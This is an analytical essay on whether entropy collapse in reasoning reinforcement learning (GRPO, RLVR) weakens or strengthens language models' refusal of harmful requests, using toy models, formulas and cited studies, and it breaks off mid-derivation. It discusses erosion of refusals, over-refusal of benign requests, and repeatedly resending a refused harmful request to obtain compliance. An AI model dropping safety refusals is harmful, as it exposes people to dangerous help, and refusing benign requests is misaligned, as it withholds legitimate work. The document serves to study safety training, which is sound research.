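# Entropy collapse in reasoning reinforcement learning and the refusal of harmful requests

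## How reasoning RL lowers entropy, and why refusal might be affected

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) is a late stage in training a large language model. The model answers maths or code problems, a program checks each answer, and an optimiser makes responses like the correct ones more probable. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It raises scores a great deal, but it also makes the model's output far more predictable. Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable the output is, and entropy collapse is its fast fall to a very low level.

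Most chat models have also been trained to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The maths problems include no such requests, and it is unclear whether the narrowing affects refusal anyway. Researchers have measured entropy and refusal separately, but no published study seems to have tracked both through a reasoning-RL run, so the link between them is largely inferred.

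### One training step

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that turns any context into a distribution.

Suppose the prompt is a competition problem whose answer is 113. The training software samples eight responses, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, as in *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025). If two of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the common algorithm for this work, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the response's advantage, which is about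 +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a response, including filler words, gets the same advantage as the response. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. When all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the prompt provides no learning signal and many training recipes drop it.

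GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, where later work mostly uses a bare checker. Training maximises this objective:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and π_θ its current policy. G is the number of responses in the group, oᵢ is the i-th response, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. E is the average over prompts and sampled groups. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the current model gives token t of response i, divided by the probability the model gave that token when generating the response. The ratio starts at 1 and then changes, because the optimiser often makes several updates on one batch.

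The clip function limits that ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε, with ε usually set to 0.2. Once a rewarded token is 1.2 times as probable as it was when it was sampled, it contributes no further gradient in that batch.

The last term is the KL penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the starting one, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from it. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set it to zero by default, as do many recent recipes. This matters for refusal because the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that ties the model directly to its earlier behaviour. Even when the penalty is used, it applies to responses to training prompts, so it constrains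 replies to harmful requests only indirectly.

### What policy entropy measures

At a single position, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where s is the context so far and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An invented example, with four possible tokens at the start of a line in a solution:

| Next token | Before training | After training |
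|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.970 |
| Let | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| We | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| Alternatively | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Entropy H (nats) | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| exp(H) | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The bottom row helps interpret the unit. A distribution with entropy H is about as uncertain as an even choice among exp(H) options, so this position goes from the equivalent of roughly three equally likely options to just over one.

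Policy entropy is the average of H over all positions in the sampled responses and over a set of prompts. Cui and colleagues compute it on batches from the training set, as is usual, so a typical entropy curve describes maths or code prompts, not harmful ones. Entropy on unseen prompts has to be measured separately. Real averages are well below the 1.14 in the example because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain from the start.

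### How far and how fast it falls

Cui and colleagues trained eleven base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In every run without intervention, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. Averaged over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

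Other groups have found the same pattern. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, and saw entropy fall from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used the same model and found that the depth of the collapse depends on the training setup. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Cutting the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, still with one update per batch, lowered final entropy from 0.118 to below 0.03. The responses also became more uniform as entropy fell. Across four training settings, the number of distinct word sequences in the responses had an average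 rank correlation of 0.88 with entropy.

The close timing of the two curves, entropy down and accuracy up, led Cui and colleagues to fit a law:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of plausible options per token, the law implies that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With the constants estimated from the first 36 steps, the law predicted the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on code. Switching between GRPO and two other algorithms did not change the curve. The paper interprets these results as the model trading entropy for performance.

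Reasoning RL can improve accuracy without collapsing entropy, so if lost entropy damages refusal, that damage is not a necessary result of training a model to reason. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target, which they set at 0.366, the model's entropy before training. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, and entropy ended near 0.31. Plain GRPO with the same number of updates reached 45.0%, with entropy at 0.018.

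Cui and colleagues warned that their relation might not be universal, because projects with other models or with off-policy data (responses that a different policy produced) had reported different entropy patterns. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later sweep on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, also found that average entropy does not steadily track reasoning performance. The paper's explanation is that the average combines correct with failed solutions, and reasoning tokens with formatting tokens, so it can fall because the model lost errors, redundant phrasing, or good alternative solutions. The relation probably describes what happens when nobody intervenes. If so, an experimenter could in principle keep entropy from falling, preserve the reasoning gains, and see whether refusal behaves differently.

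### Why it falls

When a sampled token from the table belongs to a correct solution, the update raises its probability. If the token was "So", at 0.50, the other three tokens become less likely and entropy drops. If it was "Alternatively", at 0.05, probability moves away from "So" and entropy rises. Both cases occur in training, but the first is more common because the software samples "So" ten times as often, and in a reasonably competent model likely tokens lead to correct answers more often than unlikely ones do.

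Cui and colleagues turn this into a formula in two steps. Under a simplified model in which every token in every context has its own adjustable score (its logit), the change in entropy over one update is approximately minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage. Putting the two together, for a context s and learning rate η:

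ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), π(a|s) A(s,a) )

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have high advantage. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. It was concentrated in a tiny share of tokens. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

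It is less clear how well the formula predicts real training. Cui and colleagues plotted the covariance and the entropy drop at each step and found that the two curves had very similar shapes. Jin and colleagues measured both quantities under five training settings and found only weak rank correlations. They suspect this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while real runs use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter.

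The qualitative account has firmer support, which comes from an experiment rather than a derivation. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and its entropy ended at 0.015, the lowest of all their variants. Another model, trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage, ended at 0.88. Rewarding what the model already does narrows its outputs. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of each token's update on entropy and found a matching pattern: entropy-lowering updates far outweighed entropy-raising ones in the first 50 steps, and the two nearly balanced after that.

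*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for single tokens. Rewarding a token typically lowers entropy if the token's surprise, −log π(a|s), is smaller than the current entropy, and raises it if the surprise is larger. Penalising a token typically has the opposite effect. In the table, surprise equals entropy at a probability of about 0.32. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists contributing causes from other work: clipping, the reuse of old samples, and early overconfidence at a few important decision points. To stop entropy from falling, engineers mostly loosen the clipping bounds or add an entropy bonus.

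Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, the model gave higher probability to both its correct and its incorrect responses, and the gap between the two probabilities shrank.

Most of these runs are RL-Zero runs, which start from a base model with no safety tuning and so little refusal to lose. This limits what we can conclude from them about refusal in chat models. Zhang and colleagues note that within a model family, the base version generally has higher entropy than the instruction-tuned version, so the latter has less entropy to lose. But Jin and colleagues repeated their main measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and found the same increase in confidence and loss of variety.

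### Where refusal comes from

A base model continues text, so it may follow a harmful question with an answer, another question or a forum post. Refusal comes from later training. Developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations, some of which answer a harmful request with a short apology and no help. Preference training often follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which a reward model learns from human judgements of responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a KL penalty for drifting too far. Where human raters prefer refusals, the reward model scores refusals higher. In contrast to reasoning RL, preference training can include harmful prompts, and the reward depends on how the model handles them.

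Training a model to refuse selectively is harder than training it simply to refuse. In a comparison in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), fine-tuning on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to saturation, but the same models also refused benign requests. A well-tuned model has to refuse harmful requests often but refuse rarely overall, since most requests are harmless.

We can treat refusing and answering as two response modes, meaning kinds of reply regardless of wording. A mode with less than half of the probability on a given prompt is a minority mode on that prompt. Refusal is a minority mode on a request for a soup recipe, with a probability close to zero, but it should be the majority mode by a wide margin on a request for the synthesis of a nerve agent. On harmful requests, the distribution may already be narrow before any further training. *Beyond SFT* (2025) measured entropy at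 the points where reasoning models pause to reflect, and every model variant had lower entropy on AttaQ, a set of questions that invite harmful answers, than on problems from the AIME maths competition.

When sampled repeatedly on prompts that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) drew 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, using five chains of reasoning with five final answers apiece, and graded each output from 0 to 1 for harmful help. A prompt counted as consistently refusing if at least 80% of its scores fell below 0.2, and as consistently complying if at least 80% exceeded 0.8. The study discarded the rest to get a clean contrast between refusal and compliance. The discarded prompts may be the most informative for studying how entropy affects refusal,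 because a modest change in the output distribution can shift them toward either refusal or compliance.

### Refusal rate and unsafe rate

"Safety" refers to two different measures in this literature. The refusal rate is the share of sampled responses that decline the request. The unsafe rate is the share that a human or automatic judge marks as giving harmful help. The two rates do not add up to one, because some responses neither refuse nor give harmful help. They may miss the point, ramble, or be too vague to be useful.

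Suppose a model gives 100 responses to harmful prompts, of which 70 decline, 20 give real help and 10 are useless. Its refusal rate is 70% and its unsafe rate is 20%. After further training, 55 decline, 20 give real help and 25 are useless. The refusal rate has dropped by 15 percentage points, but the unsafe rate hasn't changed. A paper that reports only the unsafe rate would correctly find no change in safety by that measure, but would miss the drop in refusals. The unsafe rate can also rise while the refusal rate stays constant, because responses that used to be useless may become useful if reasoning RL makes a model more capable.

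*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that a classifier labels harmful. A low rate does not show that the model refused.

### Three views of the effect on refusal

The squeezing hypothesis is that entropy collapse in reasoning RL makes a model less likely to refuse, even on prompts unlike those in training. Training rewards worked answers, so their probability would rise, while the probability of unrewarded responses, including refusals, would fall.

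A rival view is that entropy collapse is sharpening, meaning that training makes the likely responses to each prompt more likely at the expense of unlikely ones, as lowering the sampling temperature does. Refusal is already the likely response to a clearly harmful prompt, so on this view the model would refuse more reliably after training.

The remaining view is that refusal stays roughly the same. Cho and colleagues argue that when task success and safety are statistically independent, training on a verifiable reward improves task success without changing safety.

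## The case that entropy collapse makes refusal rarer

The squeezing hypothesis is a chain of four premises:

1. Concentration: on the training prompts, reasoning RL moves probability towards response modes that earn reward.
2. Squeezing: rare modes that earn no reward lose share.
3. Membership: on maths and code prompts, refusal is one of those rare, unrewarded modes.
4. Transfer: the loss carries over to other prompts, harmful ones included, because the same parameters produce every reply.

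No one seems to have published the whole argument as it applies to refusal. Its individual premises have supporters, most of whom are writing about correct solutions to maths problems.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) come closest to making this case in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They argue that RL mainly reinforces whatever the model already found likely, that rare correct answers get small and infrequent updates, and that learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less probable. These claims cover concentration, squeezing and transfer, but for maths solutions rather than refusals. Other papers support parts of the argument. For example, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes a compounding penalty on valid solution paths that the model seldom visits.

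A checker that compares final answers gives no reward for a refusal. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give an unjustified refusal of an answerable problem a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. They also found that "I don't know" replies to unanswerable questions became much rarer after maths RL. This is only an analogy for safety refusals, because an instruction attached to each question invited the "I don't know" reply, so the model could give it during training and score zero, whereas nothing in a maths problem invites a safety refusal.

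The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention and a larger "safety/privacy surface" among the side effects of RLVR. But it attributes the larger surface to longer reasoning traces, not to lost entropy, and calls the side effects "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR".

Reasoning RL does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lineages of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same kind of reasoning RL. RL further reduced the remaining variety of meaning in the Instruct lineage, but increased it in the Think lineage on most tasks, chiefly code and summarisation. The paper's explanation is that Think's variety had already fallen to its lowest level before RL began. If so, the effect of reasoning RL on refusal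 may depend on how much earlier training has narrowed the model's outputs.

### What happens on one training prompt

A toy model shows how the squeeze would work on a single prompt. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real model.

Suppose the model picks among a few response modes. Each mode has an adjustable score z_a, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_a, so that each probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. Mode a earns reward r_a, and the average reward is J = Σₐ p_a r_a. Training moves each score along its gradient:

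dJ/dz_a = p_a (r_a − J)

The bracket is the mode's advantage. The factor p_a in front of it makes the gradient on a mode's own score proportional to how often the model produces that mode. If refusal has probability 0.001 on a maths problem and the average reward is 0.6, the gradient on refusal's score is 0.001 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.0006, which is close to zero.

Refusal can still lose share, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Its log-probability changes by the change in its own score minus the probability-weighted average change over all modes. When refusal is rare, its own term drops out:

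d log p_ref / dt ≈ − Σₐ p_a² (r_a − J)

Here t is training time, and the sum runs over the modes that the model does produce. Three cases:

| Correct answer | Wrong answers | J | Rate of change of log p_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | one, at 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.048 |
| 0.3 | one, at 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.084 |
| 0.3 | seven, at 0.1 each | 0.3 | −0.042 |

In the top row the sum is 0.36 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.048, so refusal shrinks. In the middle row it is 0.09 × 0.7 − 0.49 × 0.3 = −0.084, so refusal grows. There, training takes probability away from a dominant wrong answer, and every other mode gains, including refusal, which earns no reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast refusal shrinks or grows on a given prompt, but not which of the two happens.

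The growth in the middle row is temporary. With one correct and one wrong answer, refusal's share stays proportional to the square root of the product of their probabilities. If training takes the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.99, refusal's share rises by about 9% by the time the correct answer reaches 0.5, then falls to about 22% of its starting value. The bottom row is more typical of hard maths problems, where errors are spread over many answers. There, refusal's share shrinks from the start, even though the model is usually wrong.

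Many training updates also come from problems on which refusal would become rarer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that with the usual small number of samples per problem, most updates go to problems that the model can already solve reliably given many attempts. Those updates sharpen the policy without extending what it can solve. The experiments used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold at larger scales.

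So the toy model supports squeezing on maths prompts, but models don't need to refuse maths problems. If the probability of refusal there falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000, users won't notice, and the change will barely affect the training run. At 1 in 100,000, one pass over 17,000 problems with eight samples each would produce one or two refusals. The rarer refusal is in training, the weaker the direct pressure on it, so any loss of refusal on harmful requests has to come almost entirely through transfer from maths prompts.

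### Published accounts of the squeeze

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same gradient and compare two outcomes, i and j, with advantages a_i and a_j:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one with probability 0.4. Both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.4, so the log-ratio between them grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The more common solution becomes increasingly likely relative to the other, even though the checker rewards both equally. The log-ratio grows faster as that solution becomes more common, and the paper concludes that this feedback makes collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, however well the model explores.

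"Inevitable" is too strong for reasoning RL. The advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises, which slows the drift, and a GRPO group with only correct responses produces no update at all. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the objective as indifferent to how the model divides probability among correct answers. This is compatible with the drift, because every split earns the same reward but gradient ascent favours whichever solution started with the highest probability. A KL penalty, which the equation leaves out, also counteracts the drift.

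Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with four equally good high-reward regions. The model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model covered all four, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

On a single prompt, the proof applies even to a behaviour that the model never samples. If j is a refusal with almost no probability, the second term vanishes and leaves p_i a_i, so any common outcome with a positive advantage gains on refusal even if no refusal appears in a batch. But the proof concerns a bandit, a problem with one situation and a choice of outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the loss would spread to other prompts. Refusal also differs from the lost solutions in the paper, which were all worth keeping. The proposed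 fix makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, and refusing a maths problem earns zero reward, so the fix would not preserve refusal on those problems.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, give an account at the level of single tokens. They sort updates by whether the token was likely and whether the response was correct:

| | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
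|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Exploitation: entropy falls | Error-correction: entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Exploration: entropy rises | Suppression: entropy falls |

Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb sets the line between likely and unlikely. Collapse occurs when exploitation and suppression together outweigh the other two.

The formula behind the table predicts entropy changes in real training fairly well. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes, compared with 0.08 for the covariance formula of Cui and colleagues. Hao and colleagues attribute the older formula's poor predictions to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch, whereas Jin and colleagues suspected the optimiser.

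Suppression is the token-level version of the squeeze. When the model samples an unlikely token and its answer is wrong, the update makes that token even less likely. Hao and colleagues tested this by loosening the lower clipping bound, which lets more of these updates through, and entropy collapsed further. A refusal on a maths problem would fall into the same category, since it would open with unlikely tokens and score zero.

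However, a token can belong to a cell of the table only if it appears in a sampled response. A refusal that never appears is not suppressed in this sense, and can lose probability only because other tokens gain it. The derivation also assumes that the scores in each context are independent of those in every other context, so an update on a maths problem cannot affect the reply to a harmful request under this assumption.

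### How many solutions reasoning RL loses

Both of those accounts are mostly theoretical. The best source on the size of the losses in real models is *The Invisible Leash?* by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025). They count a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of many sampled responses passes the checker. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses per question for the main maths comparisons. They then compared each RL-trained model with the model it started from, question by question.

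| Model after RL | Solved by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, including two tested only on mathematical tasks. Some gains and losses are bound to be luck, because a solution with a probability near 1 in 8,192 can appear in one set of samples and not the next. Luck alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, but ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

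The trained models lost only a small share of the questions their starting models could solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2 could still solve 93% of them, and both 14B models could still solve 99%. These losses also occurred alongside much better first attempts. On a leg-counting task, the first version of ProRL succeeded on 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, it succeeded on 30% and the starting model on 40%.

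Longer training increased the losses and reduced the gains. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 and lost the ability to solve 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data seems to avoid these losses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same training problems, fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. This suggests that the losses come from how RL selects its own training responses, rather than simply from training on maths.

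These results are limited evidence about refusal. A question counts as lost only when every correct solution became too rare to find, which isn't the same as losing a response mode, since a model could drop half its methods for a problem and still count as solving it. ProRL also lost support even though its average token entropy rose, so such losses can occur without entropy collapse as usually measured.

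Wu and colleagues measured how likely a model found text that it had not written, before and after RL. They used reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and computed their perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, which is higher when the model finds the text less likely. On 2024 AIME problems that the model could solve neither before nor after RL, the perplexity of the Claude traces rose from 8.76 to 14.91. The traces became more likely on questions that the model could solve only after RL. On olympiad problems of this kind, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

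This is fairly good evidence that RL can make foreign text less probable without sampling it. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the traces were attempts at maths problems, and a refusal of a harmful request is a different kind of text in a different context.

### A shift towards answering

Transfer could take several forms. The simplest is a shift towards answering, which lowers the log-odds of refusing by a similar amount on every prompt. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Taking one nat off them divides the odds of refusing by about 2.72. As an illustration:

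| Refusal share before | Refusal share after |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |

This shift would be hard to see in an evaluation of blatantly harmful requests, because the refusal rate would only fall from 99% to about 97%. But the share of requests the model doesn't refuse would nearly triple, from 1% to 2.7%. The shift would be clearest on borderline prompts.

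Maths prompts alone seem unlikely to produce a whole nat. If the toy model is given one shared parameter that raises the score of every answering mode, right or wrong, on every prompt, that parameter's gradient on a maths problem is p_ref × J, the refusal probability times the average reward. With a refusal probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 0.6, the gradient is 0.0006. The gap between the correct and wrong scores widens at 0.48, or 800 times as fast. The shared parameter's gradient is small because the parameter only trades refusing for answering, and the model already answers almost all of these prompts.

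*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the same dependence for GRPO when a model must choose between two verdicts. If h is the probability of one verdict, a prompt pushes the model towards the higher-reward verdict with a strength proportional to h(1 − h). This factor is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.001 when one verdict has a probability of 0.001.

Their experiments also show that transfer can be strong when both verdicts do occur. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to say whether Python functions were correct or buggy, and in one run the RL data contained only buggy programs. The share of correct programs that the model recognised as correct fell from 80% before RL to zero after 30 steps. In a separate logic task, they compared the gradients of different questions. An update on one class of question moved verdicts on the other class about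 as much as verdicts on its own class, as if training were adjusting a single bias that all the questions shared.

That is the clearest case here of a behaviour vanishing on prompts outside the training set. But during training the model often labelled buggy programs "correct", which earned less reward than the alternative. The training and test prompts also used the same question and format. Maths training doesn't penalise safety refusals in this way, and harmful requests don't share a question or format with maths problems.

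Even a tiny push towards answering could add up if it had the same sign on every maths prompt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses a model in which N problems each have their own parameter and also share one. Each private parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects signal from all N problems. To test this, Ding trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

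Ding's result comes from label-free RL, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. "Collapse" there means giving the same answer to every problem. Training with correct labels removes much of the feedback from the model's own answers to its reward. Ding cites an analysis of labelled training by Fan and colleagues, which found that collapse can spread between related queries, but it covers only a single update on a pair of queries.

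### Transfer without any refusals in training

The effect would be stronger if it came through parameters that also help with maths. Suppose correct solutions more often begin by restating the task and laying out a plan. Training would reinforce that opening even if the model never refused anything during training. If the habit then spread to harmful requests, it would compete with the apology that usually opens a refusal. This is speculative, and no study seems to have measured it for refusal, but there is a parallel in reasoning tasks.

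Nguyen and colleagues describe an example in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate at first on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of undergraduate-level problems. As RL proceeded, the model steadily gave up code on Minerva too, and its performance dropped on the problems it had previously solved with code. The model had therefore carried a preference from the training problems over to test problems where it reduced accuracy. Losing a response mode, as the model did here, is closer to losing refusal than losing a particular solution is. Unlike refusal, though, code was common during training and competed directly for reward.

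They also measured interference more generally. To first order, an update on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to another problem x′ by

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η K A(x, y)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. When K is positive, rewarding y makes y′ likelier, and when K is negative it makes y′ rarer. Nothing in the formula requires the model to have sampled y′. In principle it applies to a refusal of a harmful request as well as to a maths solution, and the open question is the size and sign of K for such a pair.

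The team sampled four responses to each maths training problem from the starting model and tracked their probabilities during RL. The correct responses became steadily less likely. Updates also interfered more with responses outside their batch as training went on, changing their probabilities by larger amounts. After about 300 steps, the model solved fewer problems than before RL when given 256 attempts at each. Checkpoints with more interference had a larger drop in the number of problems solved.

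The usual safeguards did little to prevent this. Clipping kept the probability ratios stable on the training batch, but violations of the same bounds grew steadily on the tracked responses. A KL penalty is also weak here because it averages over what the current model produces, so it barely registers the loss of a response that has already become rare. If refusals of harmful prompts started to decline, neither mechanism would be likely to stop the decline.

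However, interference may weaken as tasks become less related. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one maths problem at a time. When a model relearned one problem, its success on that problem rose from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but its success on a related family of problems, which it had already mastered, fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. On a broader development set, the score only fell from 78.1 to 75.0. A request for bomb-making instructions is presumably less related to a maths problem than anything in that development set.

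Some evidence also counts against a uniform shift. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The GRPO-trained models refused more often than their baselines on harmless ethics questions, but less often on questions about events after their training data ended. A uniform shift towards answering would have lowered both rates. These rates are averages over several models, and neither set of questions consists of harmful requests, so the result doesn't rule out a shift on those. But it makes it unlikely that reasoning RL simply weakens one general tendency to refuse.

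Transfer can also push different prompts in different directions. Ding's analysis includes a second kind of coupling, in which sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in whatever answer it already prefers on the others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports something similar in a language model, also without labels. The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3 cases. In the rest, it amplified the model's existing preference, and this effect could carry over to unseen problems. The same effect would make refusal more likely on a harmful request that the model already tends to refuse.

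## The case that lower entropy strengthens refusal

The sharpening view predicts that a safety-tuned model will refuse clearly harmful requests more reliably after reasoning RL, because the few samples in which it complies will become even rarer. At the same time, the model could stop refusing maths problems altogether.

### Rare overall, common on harmful prompts

The squeezing hypothesis starts from the rarity of refusal, but refusal is rare only on average over all prompts.

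Sharpening a model can make it refuse harmful requests more reliably while refusing less often overall. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and that the model refuses each harmful prompt with probability 0.95 and each harmless one with probability 0.002. We expect about 11.5 refusals. If we sharpen the model by squaring the probabilities of refusing and answering on each prompt and rescaling them to sum to one, the probability of refusal rises to 0.997 on the harmful prompts and falls to 0.000004 on the harmless ones. The expected number of refusals drops to 10.0.

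The software draws each response from the distribution for one prompt, never from the pooled distribution, so it is a mistake to square the pooled refusal rate of 1.15%. Doing so would give about 0.01%, which would make it look as if refusals had disappeared.

A supporter of the squeezing hypothesis can reply that if refusals almost never appear in a batch of maths problems, training neither reinforces them nor corrects a side effect that weakens them elsewhere. That is a fair point about transfer, but it doesn't establish whether the side effect weakens or strengthens refusal.

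### The arithmetic of sharpening

If p is the probability of refusing a given prompt, sharpening with exponent α changes it to

p′ = p^α / ( p^α + (1 − p)^α )

| Refusal share before | Squared (α = 2) | Fourth power (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The formula multiplies the log-odds of refusing by α, so the more common response to a prompt, refusing or answering, becomes more common, and an even split doesn't change. A shift towards answering instead subtracts the same amount from the log-odds on every prompt. Both predict fewer refusals on prompts that the model mostly answers, but on prompts that it mostly refuses, the formula predicts more refusals and the shift predicts fewer.

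Lower entropy could usefully strengthen a safety-tuned model's refusals. Someone who keeps resending a harmful request that the model refuses 90% of the time needs 10 attempts, on average, to get a response that isn't a refusal. Squaring the probabilities of refusal and non-refusal, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises that average to 82.

### Why wording matters

The table treats refusing and answering as two options, but a model produces particular strings of text, and each mode contains many of them. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, while harmful answers can be worded in countless ways. Suppose refusal is the minority mode on some prompt, and the strings within each mode are equally likely:

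| | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Number of strings | 3 | 70 |
| Probability of each string | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Share after | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Squaring the probability of every string and rescaling takes refusal from 30% to 81%. Each refusal string was ten times as likely as each answer, and sharpening rewards likely strings, whatever their mode's total share. For a small amount of sharpening, the log-odds of refusing grow at the rate

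log( p_ref / p_ans ) + H_ans − H_ref

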